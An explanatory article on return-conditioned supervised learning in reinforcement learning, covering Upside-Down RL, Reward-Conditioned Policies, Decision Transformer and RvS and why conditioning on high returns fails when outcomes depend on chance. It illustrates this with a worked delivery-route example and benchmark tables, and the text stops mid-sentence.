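# Return-conditioned supervised learning and its failure in stochastic environments

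## Policies, returns and the part played by chance

Return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) is a family of methods for teaching a computer program to make decisions from records of earlier decisions. Each record contains the situations, the actions taken, and the result. The program learns to predict the action from the situation and the result. To use the program, an operator supplies the current situation and a high result, then carries out the action it predicts. Decision Transformer, from 2021, is the best-known example. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting for reward, but their training procedure comes from ordinary prediction. Their main weakness is that a good result can follow a poor decision by chance, and the records do not show when this happened.

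### One driver, two routes

A driver leaves the same depot every morning with a parcel for the same customer. The ring road always takes 40 minutes. The road through the centre reaches a bridge after 10 minutes. The bridge is clear on one morning in four, and the rest of the trip then takes 10 minutes. On the other mornings it is jammed, and she can either queue, which takes 50 more minutes, or turn off through the back streets, which takes 40. The firm awards 60 points for the delivery and deducts one point for every minute on the road.

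The *state* is the situation at the moment of choice, such as standing at the depot, or at the bridge with the traffic at a halt. An *action* is one of the choices available there. Each action brings a *reward*, here the points won or lost on that leg of the trip. A *trajectory* is the record of one whole trip, with its states, actions and rewards in order. The *return* is the sum of those rewards. Many textbooks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which isn't necessary for a trip across town. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each available action, in every state.

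Suppose that several drivers made this trip on 500 mornings and the firm kept a log.

| Choice at the depot | Bridge | Choice at the bridge | Trips | Minutes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | – | – | 300 | 40 | 20 |
| Centre | clear | drive on | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Centre | jammed | turn off | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Centre | jammed | queue | 50 | 60 | 0 |

The usual mathematical frame for such a problem is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), writes the probability of a trajectory τ in this frame as a product:

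$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p_S(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; p_R(r_t \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $p_0$ gives the starting state, $\pi$ is the policy, $p_S$ gives the next state and $p_R$ gives the reward. The driver controls only $\pi$, so she can choose the centre road but cannot ensure that the bridge is clear.

A policy therefore determines a distribution of possible returns, and comparing two policies requires summarising each distribution as a single number. The standard choice is the *expected return*, the average over many repetitions; *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the optimal policy as the one that maximises it. The ring road has an expected return of 20, while the centre road, with the habits of the drivers in the log, averages 15. The centre still beats the ring road on one morning in four, so a driver who tries each once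 may wrongly conclude that the centre is better. Over 250 working days, the ring road earns 5,000 points and the centre about 3,750, and chance would typically change the centre's total by only about 240. When someone makes the same kind of decision many times, their average return will be very close to the expected return.

Maximising the average return is a choice of objective, and people dispute it. Murphy's overview cites the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal, and adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals. If the parcel holds medicine that is useless after 25 minutes, the driver should take the centre road. That is a reason to change the rewards to one point for arrival within 25 minutes and nothing otherwise, and the centre road then has the higher expected return.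 A driver who liked gambling for its own sake would need a different objective. The failure of RCSL does not depend on this dispute, because RCSL can lead the driver to take the centre road even when the driver wants only a high average return.

### Where the randomness comes from

An environment is *deterministic* if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state and the same reward. It is *stochastic* if the results can differ. The ring road is deterministic, and the centre road is stochastic.

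The jam at the bridge is a random transition because the same action can lead to either of two next states. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the textbook example of a robot on a grid that tries to move right, succeeds with probability 0.8, and slips up or down with probability 0.1 each. Rewards can also be noisy, even when the states and actions are the same. Two trips may follow the same streets in the same time and still pay differently because only one customer tips. Similarly, a grader who scores the same essay differently on different days adds noise to the reward.

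Other agents are another source of chance. A traffic jam consists of other motorists with their own plans, whose decisions a driver can't control or reliably predict. Similarly, a board game player who makes a bad move can still win if the opponent then blunders, and the game is recorded as a win.

The last source of chance is partial observability, which means that the agent cannot see some relevant facts. For example, if the city closed a street last night, the closure is already settled when a driver sets out, but she is uncertain about it because she hasn't been told. Bista's example is a robot that has a camera image but no reading of its own speed. The robot may be moving at different velocities when it receives two identical images, so the same action can lead to different places. Murphy's overview describes a related case, in which a hidden setting stays fixed for a whole episode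 and changes between episodes, as in a video game that generates a new level each time.

Randomness and hidden information are closely related, so how much of a return is due to luck depends on what the state includes. Modellers often rewrite a stochastic environment as a deterministic one with an extra, noisy input, and *Reinforcement Learning* calls this standard practice in control theory. The only question then is whether the agent can see the input before it acts. If the driver hears a radio report on the bridge while she is still at the depot, she can take the centre when the bridge is clear and the ring road when it is jammed, for an expected return of 25. The traffic is the same as before, but she now learns most of what used to be luck before she chooses a route.

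*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) separates the randomness of a policy from the randomness of the environment. If a driver tosses a coin at the depot to pick her route, her returns will vary, but the coin toss does not count as luck because she can pick the same route again tomorrow. Luck here means the part of a return that comes from the environment's randomness and that repeating the action cannot reproduce.

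### Learning from the log

Supervised learning is the usual way to train a neural network. The training procedure takes pairs of an input and a correct answer, such as a photograph and the word "cat", and adjusts the network until its predictions match the answers. In reinforcement learning, there are usually no correct answers to train on. Bista stresses that the agent gets a reward only after it acts, sometimes long after, and cannot tell from the reward what the best action would have been.

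*Behaviour cloning* gets round this by treating the recorded action as if it were the correct answer. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which traces the method to work by Pomerleau in 1988, gives the formula:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Behaviour cloning chooses the policy that gives the highest probability to the actions in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. On the driver's log, this produces a policy that takes the ring road 60% of the time and the centre 40%, and that turns off at a jammed bridge two times in three. Its expected return is 18, the same as the drivers' average. Training does not use the log's return column.

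Even that assumes that the clone copies well. In *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaeger and Geiger (2023) describe a network that learns to steer from expert drivers. The experts stay near the middle of the lane, so the data contain no examples of returning to it. A small steering error takes the network into situations unlike any in its training, where its next error is likely to be larger.

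Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from a fixed dataset. The wider field is offline reinforcement learning, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define by its use of previously collected data, with no further collection during training. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the data is called the *behaviour policy*. Learning offline is attractive in medicine or robotics, where old records are plentiful and trial and error can hurt someone. However, the learner cannot try an action to see what happens. If no driver had ever turned off at the bridge, the log would contain no evidence about the consequences of turning off, and Bista notes that no algorithm can reliably infer the consequences of actions missing from the data without extra assumptions.

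RCSL is behaviour cloning with the return column added as an input, so Bista classes Decision Transformer as close to "conditional behavior cloning". Adding the return looks like an easy way to beat the drivers' average of 18, since the log contains much better trips.

### Averaging over outcomes

The older route to a better policy runs through *value functions*, which are estimates of expected return. V(s) is the expected return from a state onwards, under some given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state and following the policy from then on. The difference, Q minus V, is the *advantage*: how much better the action is than what the policy does there on average. The simplest way to estimate Q is to collect every recorded case of the action and average the returns, which for the centre road gives (50 × 40 + 100 × 10 + 50 × 0) / 200 = 15. Dynamic programming,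 which *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* traces to optimal control, works backwards from the end instead. At a jammed bridge, turning off is worth 20 points from there on (60 for the delivery less 40 minutes) and queueing only 10, so a sensible driver turns off and the jammed bridge is worth 20. A clear bridge is worth 50. Step back to the depot, and the centre road is worth

$$Q(\text{depot}, \text{centre}) = -10 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 50 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 20 = 17.5$$

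against 20 for the ring road. The calculation takes a maximum over the driver's choices and an average over the traffic, and it keeps the two apart. This is the step that matters for the comparison with RCSL. The lucky mornings enter with a weight of one quarter because they happen one time in four, and no amount of ambition on the driver's part can raise that weight. The same recursion, known as the Bellman equation, holds in problems with any number of steps.

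Dynamic programming proper needs to know the probabilities. Temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning apply the same recursion to sampled experience, using the current estimate of the next state's value in place of the true one. For small problems, where the estimates fit in a table, Q-learning provably converges to the right answer. Jaeger and Geiger point out that this guarantee does not hold for neural networks, whose training targets shift every time the network changes. They also describe a bias that arises because the estimates are noisy. The maximum tends to fall on an estimate that is too high, so the method overrates some actions. Chance therefore affects value-based methods too, but through estimation errors, and for a single choice between two routes the problem would fade as the log grew. Engineers have developed workable remedies for much of this, but they make the methods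 more complicated. Much of RCSL's appeal is that it needs only supervised learning, and so avoids both the recursion and the remedies.

### Skill and luck in one number

Pan and Schölkopf begin their paper with two people who each buy a lottery ticket. One wins a million. Both picked their numbers equally well, since in a fair lottery every pick has the same expected reward, and the difference between them came entirely from the draw. Nobody would study the winner's numbers for advice. With several decisions and a delayed reward the same separation is much harder to make by eye, and the paper supplies an equation for it. Without discounting, the return G of a trajectory is

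$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t A(s_t, a_t) + \sum_t B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first term is the average return from the starting state. A is the advantage of each action, which Pan and Schölkopf identify with skill. B, which represents luck, is the value of the state that followed the action minus the average value of the states that could have followed it. They derive B by treating the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second agent, "nature", and computing nature's advantage. In a deterministic environment, each action can lead to only one next state, so B is always zero and a return above the average can only come from the actions.

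Under the drivers' own policy, which serves as the baseline, the average return from the depot is 18. One logged trip on the ring road has a return of 18 + 2 + 0 = 20, because the driver's choice was two points better than average and luck added nothing. Another, through the centre on a clear morning, has a return of 18 − 3 + 25 = 40, because the driver's choice was three points worse than average and luck at the bridge added 25. The second trip's return is twice the first's, although the driver's choice was five points worse.

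The firm's log records only the totals, not these terms, so RCSL's only outcome labels are totals that mix skill and luck. Every trip that returned 40 went through the centre.

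## Upside-down reinforcement learning, reward-conditioned policies and Decision Transformer

Between 2019 and 2021, three research groups built working systems that learn from logs like the firm's. The systems used different networks and set the target in different ways, but in all three, a program labels each action in the record with the result that followed it.

Labelling after the fact, or *relabelling*, makes ordinary supervised learning possible because it turns every record into a correct example of how to reach some return. A driver who spends 50 minutes on her trip shows how to score 10, even though her trip is not an example of fast delivery. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) builds its method on the observation that actions leading to a mediocre return are optimal training data for a policy that aims for that return. The method therefore needs no expert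 demonstrations. The observation is strictly true only if the same actions would bring the same return again.

### Relabelling one trip

In one logged trip, the bridge was jammed and the driver turned off into the back streets. Her 40 minutes there consisted of three legs, so the whole trip had four steps.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | centre road | −10 | 10 |
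| 2 | bridge, jammed | turn off | −15 | 20 |
| 3 | market square | left | −15 | 35 |
| 4 | station | straight on | +50 | 50 |

The last reward is 60 points for the delivery minus 10 for the final leg. The *return-to-go* is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end, so it rises as the costs of earlier steps drop out of the sum. Each row gives one training pair. The input "depot, 10 points to come" is paired with the answer "centre road", and "jammed bridge, 20 points to come" with "turn off".

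The same trip yields more pairs if a label can total the points over only some of the remaining legs. After the choice at the depot, the total was −10 points over one leg, −25 over two, −40 over three and 10 over all four, so that one action gets four labels. The bridge adds three pairs, the market square two and the station one, for ten in all.

When the trained network is in use, the operator uses the label to request a return within a number of legs, and updates both numbers after each leg. An operator who asks for 10 points in four legs at the depot, then loses 10 points on the first leg, must ask for 20 points in three legs at the bridge. These updates keep the requests consistent with the labels from training.

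### Commands for reward and time

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) described the method in general terms. A value function predicts reward from a state and an action, whereas his controller produces an action from a state and a desired reward, hence the name *upside-down reinforcement learning*. The controller receives a command made up of two inputs, *desire*, which is the amount of reward to collect, and *horizon*, which is the time in which to collect it. A further input, *extra*, can hold other instructions, such as where to finish.

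Two algorithms run side by side: A1 acts and A2 trains the controller. At each step, A1 sets the horizon, for example to the time left in the trial, sets the desire, and feeds both to the controller with the current observation. It then samples an action from the controller's output probabilities, or on some fraction of steps takes a random action instead. For every pair of times k ≤ j in the record, A2 adds up the reward collected between them and trains the controller to reproduce the action taken at k, given that reward and the interval as inputs. From time to time, A1 passes its newest experience to A2 and receives a copy of the improved controller. A single trial of 1,000 steps gives about half a million training examples, by the same count that gave ten for the four-step trip.

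With enough data and a flexible enough network, the controller learns a conditional frequency:

$$C(a \mid s, d, h) = P(\text{action} = a \mid \text{state} = s,\ \text{reward collected} = d,\ \text{time taken} = h)$$

The controller learns how often the agent took action a in the recorded cases where this state led to this much reward in this much time. This probability can be split between several actions even when nothing in the environment is random. In Schmidhuber's example, a video game has two equally long paths around an obstacle. The controller learns to go left half the time at the fork, and then to follow the only fast route with high probability.

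Requesting an exact amount of reward is an odd way to ask for good performance, so Schmidhuber adds an on-off input that means "more than". When it is on, training sets the desired reward to half, three quarters or seven eighths of what the agent actually collected. A trip that returned 40 thus becomes an example of how to get more than 20, 30 or 35. To act, A1 switches the input on and sets the desired reward to the best result so far in that situation.

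Without that input, Schmidhuber suggests setting the desired reward to a known upper limit or, if none is known, to twice the most the agent has collected so far. Such a request lies outside the data, so the network has to generalise. If the agent then earns more than before, the new trial joins the training set and the next request is higher still. He also describes a variant in which A2 discards most of the less rewarding trials. This saves effort and biases the controller towards recent successes, but the controller may forget how to produce low reward on request.

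### The first experiments

On turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning, Barto and Dietterich wrote in 2004 that "in general, there is no way to do this." Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) quote this remark in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* and set out to see how far they could get anyway.

Their program simplifies Schmidhuber's. It trains only on stretches that run to the end of an episode, which gives one pair per step, like the rows of the table above. It begins with a few episodes of random actions and keeps a fixed-size buffer of the episodes with the highest returns so far. For the next requests, it sets the horizon to the average length of the best episodes in the buffer and draws the desired return at random between their average return and one standard deviation above it. If the best episodes average 180 with a standard deviation of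 20, the desired return falls between 180 and 200. The resulting episodes go into the buffer, and the cycle repeats. In the final tests, the program uses the lower end of that range as the desired return.

Srivastava and colleagues remark that environmental randomness helps this search by producing behaviour the agent hasn't tried. But a buffer sorted by observed return keeps episodes whose high returns came from luck as readily as those whose high returns came from good actions, and theorists later proved that upside-down reinforcement learning can diverge in stochastic environments.

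In the first version of the report, the method performed worse than two established algorithms on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task where near-optimal policies score above 200. The two algorithms were DQN (Q-learning with a deep network) and A2C (which trains a policy and a value function together). Some of the method's runs reached their level, while others stalled at lower returns. A revised version covers four tasks, with 20 runs of each algorithm per task.

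| Task | Threshold for "solved" | Result for upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 200 | solved; about level with DQN, behind A2C |
| TakeCover (dodge fireballs) | 750 | clearly ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimmer (three-link robot) | 360 | ahead of two of three baselines, level with the third |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 9,100 | most runs solved it, but much more slowly than the baselines |

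When all reward was withheld until the last step of each episode, the established algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed. On LunarLander, only one of them, a form of A2C, still did well, and only with a few of the settings tried. The upside-down agent kept most of its performance because its label is the total reward, which doesn't depend on when the reward arrives. The agents' returns also varied with the return requested. For one trained LunarLander agent tested on a range of requests, the correlation between requested and achieved returns was about 0.98.

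A plain network that receives the state and the command side by side can learn to ignore the command and still predict actions fairly well while the data are uniform. Srivastava and colleagues got more reliable results from networks in which the command multiplies the internal signals, which makes the command hard to ignore.

The paper acknowledges that relabelled episodes in a stochastic environment show what *can* fulfil a command, which need not be the best way to fulfil it. Its test requests assumed that the agent could, with high probability, repeat a return it had once observed. The paper suggests this worked because, where chance plays a limited part, an agent can notice that something unexpected has happened and respond to it. This explanation holds for a driver who finds the bridge jammed and turns off, but it doesn't help her with the choice at the depot, which she made before she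 saw the bridge.

### Schmidhuber's remedies for random outcomes

Schmidhuber introduced A1 and A2 for deterministic environments. A short part of his paper, "Probabilistic Environments", covers non-deterministic ones. It starts from the case where the same action, given the same observation, brings different rewards at different times, and makes three proposals.

The simplest fix is to replace each reward in the label with an average. The program keeps a running estimate of the immediate reward for each state-action pair, and the label becomes the sum of these estimates along the recorded path. Suppose that one customer in ten gives a tip worth 20 points. Every delivery then counts as earning 2 points in tips, and no trip gets a high label merely because its customer was generous.

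Averaging immediate rewards doesn't help with the bridge, however, because the randomness is in which state comes next. The leg from the depot always gives a reward of −10, and driving on from a clear bridge always gives 50, so averaging changes neither and the lucky trips keep their label of 40. For such cases, Schmidhuber proposes using dynamic programming to estimate the expected cumulative reward. With the values from the last section, the centre road would be labelled 17.5 at the depot and the ring road 20, so the better road would have the highest label. He acknowledges that this takes over central parts of traditional reinforcement learning. Supervised learning had looked attractive because it avoided the recursion that dynamic programming brings back.

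His other suggestion, which avoids averages, is to give the controller a unique code for the current time step, because randomness, from an algorithmic point of view, is information that the agent cannot see. The controller can then learn how the reward depended on the time, and "is not misled by a few lucky past experiences." With the date as an input, the drivers' network could learn that the centre road returned 40 on one Tuesday and 10 on the next. Elsewhere in the paper, he defends the idea by arguing that apparent randomness may come from a deterministic process, such as a pseudorandom number generator, but concedes that success at new time steps depends on how well the controller generalises.

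How much the remedy helps therefore depends on whether the traffic is predictable. If the bridge is clear every Friday, a network that takes the date as input can learn this, but if the traffic has no pattern, the date doesn't help predict it, and every 40 in the training data is still paired with the centre road. Srivastava and colleagues trained on observed returns.

### Labels by return and by advantage

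Kumar and colleagues developed reward-conditioned policies at about the same time and compared two labels. The variant RCP-R uses the return-to-go, with later rewards discounted. RCP-A uses an estimate of the advantage, which it gets by subtracting from that return the value of the state:

$$Z_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t} r_{t'} - \hat V(s_t)$$

Here γ is the discount factor and $\hat V$ is a value function learned by a second network. The subtraction makes labels comparable between states. A return-to-go of 20 is the best a driver can get at a jammed bridge but would be very poor at a clear one, whereas "five points better than usual" means much the same at both. The label still includes luck, because its first term is a single observed return that contains all of Pan and Schölkopf's luck terms. At the depot, a trip through the centre on a clear morning is labelled 40 − 18 = 22, and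 a trip on the ring road is labelled 2. Later systems estimate the first term by averaging over outcomes in various ways.

The choice of target comes from a formal argument. Kumar and colleagues look for the distribution of trajectories with the highest expected return that stays within a set distance of the distribution in the data. The solution weights each trajectory by an exponential of its return Z, and it splits into two factors:

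$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) = p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}$$

where $p_\mu$ describes the data and β sets how strongly the solution favours high returns. The left-hand factor justifies the supervised learning: for a given return, do what the data did. The right-hand factor says to ask for high returns more often than they occur. In practice the program draws its targets from a bell curve, whose centre and width it updates with a soft version of the maximum of the labels so far. For a test it asks for the centre plus one standard deviation.

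To turn the left-hand factor into a policy, Kumar and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory, given Z, as a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's ordinary transition probabilities. This is exact in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one, conditioning on a return can change the transition probabilities as well as the action probabilities. In the drivers' log, the bridge was clear on every trip that returned 40, although the ordinary probability of a clear bridge is one in four. The driver can copy the route taken on those trips but not the traffic conditions.

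RCP-A did much better than RCP-R on all four standard tasks tested, with five runs each. It scored 238 on LunarLander, compared with the score of around 150 that Kumar and colleagues give for the first upside-down agent. It also beat TRPO and matched or beat PPO, two widely used policy-search algorithms, though the best methods of the time scored much higher. Both variants improved when training also gave more weight to actions with high labels.

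"Reward-Conditioned Policies" then tested both RCP-A and RCP-R on fixed datasets from a partially trained policy. RCP-A beat the policy that had produced the data. RCP-R did about as well as plain behaviour cloning, so the return label barely helped.

Part of the weakness of RCP-R may come from a mismatch between how it trains and how it acts. Srivastava and colleagues point out that it trains on the return-to-go but, when it acts, draws one target at the start and holds it fixed. In a task that gives a reward of one per step, late states are paired only with small returns in training, but with a large target when the policy acts.

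### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, replaced the small networks of the earlier systems with a transformer, the architecture behind GPT and other language models. A language model reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next. Chen and colleagues write a trajectory as such a sequence, with three tokens for each step:

$$\dots,\ \hat R_t,\ s_t,\ a_t,\ \hat R_{t+1},\ s_{t+1},\ a_{t+1},\ \dots$$

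$\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go. The trip in the table would begin "10, depot, centre road, 20, jammed bridge, turn off". The order matters because each token can draw only on earlier ones. When the model predicts an action, it has already received the return-to-go and state for that step.

The model doesn't see the whole episode. It receives the last K steps, 3K tokens, and this stretch is its context window. K was 30 for most of the Atari games, 50 for Pong, and 20 for the walking robots. A learned layer converts each kind of token to a common format, and a code for the time step goes into all three tokens of that step. Training minimises the error in the predicted actions, which for games with a fixed set of buttons means

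$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} \log \pi\big(a_t \mid \hat R_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{<t}\big)$$

with the subscripts running back no further than the window. For robots, whose actions are continuous, squared error takes the place of the logarithm. The model could also learn to predict states and returns, but Chen and colleagues found that this did not improve the results.

At run time, the operator supplies a target return and the starting state. The model produces an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The program then subtracts the reward from the target and appends the updated target, the action and the new state to the sequence. Unlike upside-down reinforcement learning, Decision Transformer collects no new experience, so the operator has to know which return to request. On Atari, the targets were roughly one or five times the highest return in the data.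 On the robot tasks, they followed the scores of expert policies, except on HalfCheetah, where half the expert score worked better.

The Atari data came from a DQN agent as it learned. Chen and colleagues used 1% of its experience, half a million steps, on four games. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player. Each score for Decision Transformer and cloning is an average of three runs. CQL, or Conservative Q-Learning, is a value-based method that keeps its value estimates low for actions missing from the data.

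| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning | Cloning the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Decision Transformer's Breakout score has a spread of 97.5 over only three runs, so its lead over CQL is uncertain. On Qbert, it clearly did worse than CQL. Cutting the context window K to a single step lowered its scores considerably, to 73.9 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps let the model identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing.

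The robot experiments used D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, with three simulated walkers and three grades of data for each. "Medium" data comes from a policy about a third as good as an expert. "Medium-replay" contains all the data an agent collected while training to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium with expert data. Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over these nine datasets, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning.

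Return conditioning again did better when reward was delayed. When all reward was withheld until the end of the episode, CQL's score on the medium-expert data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3. In a grid world where the agent had to pick up a key long before it reached the door, Decision Transformer had a success rate of 94.6% after training on 10,000 random trajectories, compared with 13.3% for CQL.

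### A smaller network and a cruder filter

These scores don't show how much the transformer contributed. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler method, *percentile behaviour cloning*, which clones only the top X% of episodes by return and uses no target return. With X at 10, it averaged 56.7 over eight robot datasets, slightly more than Decision Transformer. It did badly on Atari, as the table above shows. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, because a tenth of an already small dataset leaves little to learn from, while Decision Transformer can still learn from the trajectories that the filter discards. They add that choosing the right X requires testing the resulting policies, which defeats the purpose of learning offline.

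Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, replaced the transformer with a network of two fully connected layers of 1,024 units each. Its only inputs are the current state and a label, which for the reward-conditioned version, RvS-R, is the average reward per step over the rest of the episode. They also reran CQL on a corrected release of the datasets, because its published scores came from an older release and were no longer comparable. The last column below gives their average scores over the nine datasets that Chen and colleagues used.

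| Method | Random data | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Average without random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2.9 | 56.9 | 26.9 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 2.6 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 104.3 | 74.0 |
| RvS-R | 3.8 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 100.0 | 71.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 3.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 100.8 | 74.7 |
| CQL, rerun | 10.1 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 99.1 | 80.6 |

The small network and the filter both come within three points of Decision Transformer. CQL has moved from 11 points behind to 6 ahead. Much of its lead comes from the medium-replay data, the most mixed of the three grades. CQL also does best on data from random behaviour.

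Emmons and colleagues also tested how RvS-R used its label by asking for a range of returns on a dataset that mixed data from a medium and an expert policy. The agent achieved only two distinct returns. A target of 100 gave about 70, and a target of 110 gave about 105. The network had in effect learned to pick one of two groups of trajectories to imitate, which the filter does explicitly. RvS-R therefore needs a well-chosen target, just as the filter needs a well-chosen X. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for every task, and they list a truly offline way of choosing the target as an open problem.

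On other tasks, the return was a much worse label than the goal. In six maze datasets where a four-legged robot must reach a given place, RvS-R averaged 25.6 and Decision Transformer 19.8, while the same small network as RvS-R averaged 53.5 with the destination as its label. In a simulated kitchen, that network scored 1.0 with the return as its label and 54.0 with the goal.

These scores are all now out of date. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) feed the return into the state instead of giving it a separate token, which shortens the sequence by a third. Still using the D4RL test suite, they report a score of 94.2 on the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, compared with 86.8 for the original Decision Transformer.

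### Why luck did not show

In all of these experiments, the agent could nearly always reproduce a high return from the training data by repeating the actions that led to it.

The clearest case is a small demonstration by Chen and colleagues, who generated 1,000 random walks on a network of 20 points and asked the model for the shortest route to a goal. The walks varied widely in length, but only because of the walker's choices, since a move along an existing link always succeeds. Pan and Schölkopf do not count this variation in the policy as luck. Copying the steps of a short walk therefore always produces a short walk. The model found routes close to the shortest possible, including some that appeared nowhere in the data.

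The walking robots are nearly as predictable. A physics simulator computes the next position from the current one and the forces applied, so chance enters mainly through small differences in the starting position, which the agent can see. The D4RL walkers run in the MuJoCo simulator, and Srivastava and colleagues describe their own two MuJoCo tasks as less stochastic than their other two. An Atari emulator is also deterministic, although experimenters often add randomness, for example by occasionally repeating the last button press. Chen and colleagues do not measure how much of the variation in their returns came from the environment.

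TakeCover doesn't fit this account, because its monsters appear at random and a player can survive longer through luck. Upside-down reinforcement learning still did well on it, probably because the player sees each fireball and can only step left or right, and the step that gives the best chance of a very long game also gives the longest game on average. The driver at the depot faces a different kind of choice, because the road with the highest possible return has the lower average.

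None of the benchmark tasks centred on a choice like hers. Percentile cloning would have failed on the firm's log, because the best tenth of the 500 trips are exactly the 50 on which a driver took the centre road and found the bridge clear. Chen and colleagues left the problem to future work and suggested that a model might condition on a whole distribution of returns in stochastic environments.

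## What a policy learns when it is conditioned on a high return

Given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit them, RCSL arrives at a policy with an exact formula, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive in a few lines. Let μ be the behaviour policy and R* the target return. Like Schmidhuber's controller, the policy is the conditional frequency of the action given the state and R*, and Bayes' rule turns it round:

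$$\pi(a \mid s, R^*) = \frac{P(a, R^* \mid s)}{P(R^* \mid s)} = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R^* \mid s, a)}{P(R^* \mid s)}$$

The first factor on the right is how often the behaviour policy took the action. The fraction divides the chance of hitting the target after this action by the overall chance of hitting it from this state. If an action doubles that chance, the conditioned policy takes it twice as often as the behaviour policy did. The conditioned policy gives zero probability to actions that never led to the target.

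In the drivers' log, one trip in ten returned 40. The centre road returned 40 one time in four, and the ring road never did. If the operator asks for 40 at the depot, the policy takes the centre road with probability 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.1 = 1, where 0.4 is the centre road's share of all logged trips. If the operator asks for 20, the policy always takes the ring road, which has the better average return. Asking for 40 therefore gives the driver a lower return on average than asking for 20.

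### The chance of a hit

The formula has no term for what happens when an action misses the target. If a jam at the bridge held drivers up for five hours instead of 40 or 50 minutes, the policy, asked for 40 minutes, would still send every driver through the centre.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues relate this to distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns after an action. A value function summarises that distribution by its mean. RCSL instead uses the likelihood of the target return under it, multiplied by the behaviour policy's probability of choosing the action. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that, with a high target, RCSL selects actions whose returns have a high upper tail instead of a high expectation.

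Even slight randomness can make a return-conditioned policy perform badly. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with their symbolic probability set to 1%, the first action always gives a reward of 0.99, while the second gives 1 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. Both actions appear equally often in the data. Conditioning on a return of 1 rules out the first action, because it never gave 1, so the policy always takes the second and earns 0.01 on average. Lowering the target to 0.99 would fix this.

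Another of their examples has no such repair. A good action yields a return of 1 on 99% of tries and a bad one on 1%, and both otherwise yield 0, but the behaviour policy took the good action only 1% of the time. That rarity has nothing to do with the action's merit, yet it exactly cancels its higher success rate. The two actions are equally common among the cases that returned 1, since 0.01 × 0.99 equals 0.99 × 0.01. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, when it could have averaged 0.99. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the data, gives an even lower average.

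The same dependence on the behaviour policy can also hide the problem. Rawat simulated a shop that sets prices over 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items to a random number of customers. A small return-conditioned network earned 97.0% of the best possible average, Decision Transformer earned 96.3%, and behaviour cloning, which ignores returns, earned 96.8%. The logged prices were already close to optimal, so a policy that stayed near them did well regardless of how much the return label helped. The target return was also only about the optimal policy's average, well below the most a lucky run could earn.

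### A gamble that more data cannot correct

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) introduces a small gambling environment to isolate the failure. It has one decision and three actions, and the behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time.

| Action | Payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | the highest prize of the three, or a heavy loss | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, at even odds | −2.5 |
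| Safe action | always 1 | 1 |

The long shot would average −5 if, for example, it won 5 or lost 15 with equal probability. Anyone who averages the payoffs of each action will take the safe one every time and earn 1.

Now suppose that the operator asks for a return of 1. The long shot never pays 1, the small gamble pays it half the time, and the safe action always does. Overall, half of the recorded plays returned 1, so the formula gives

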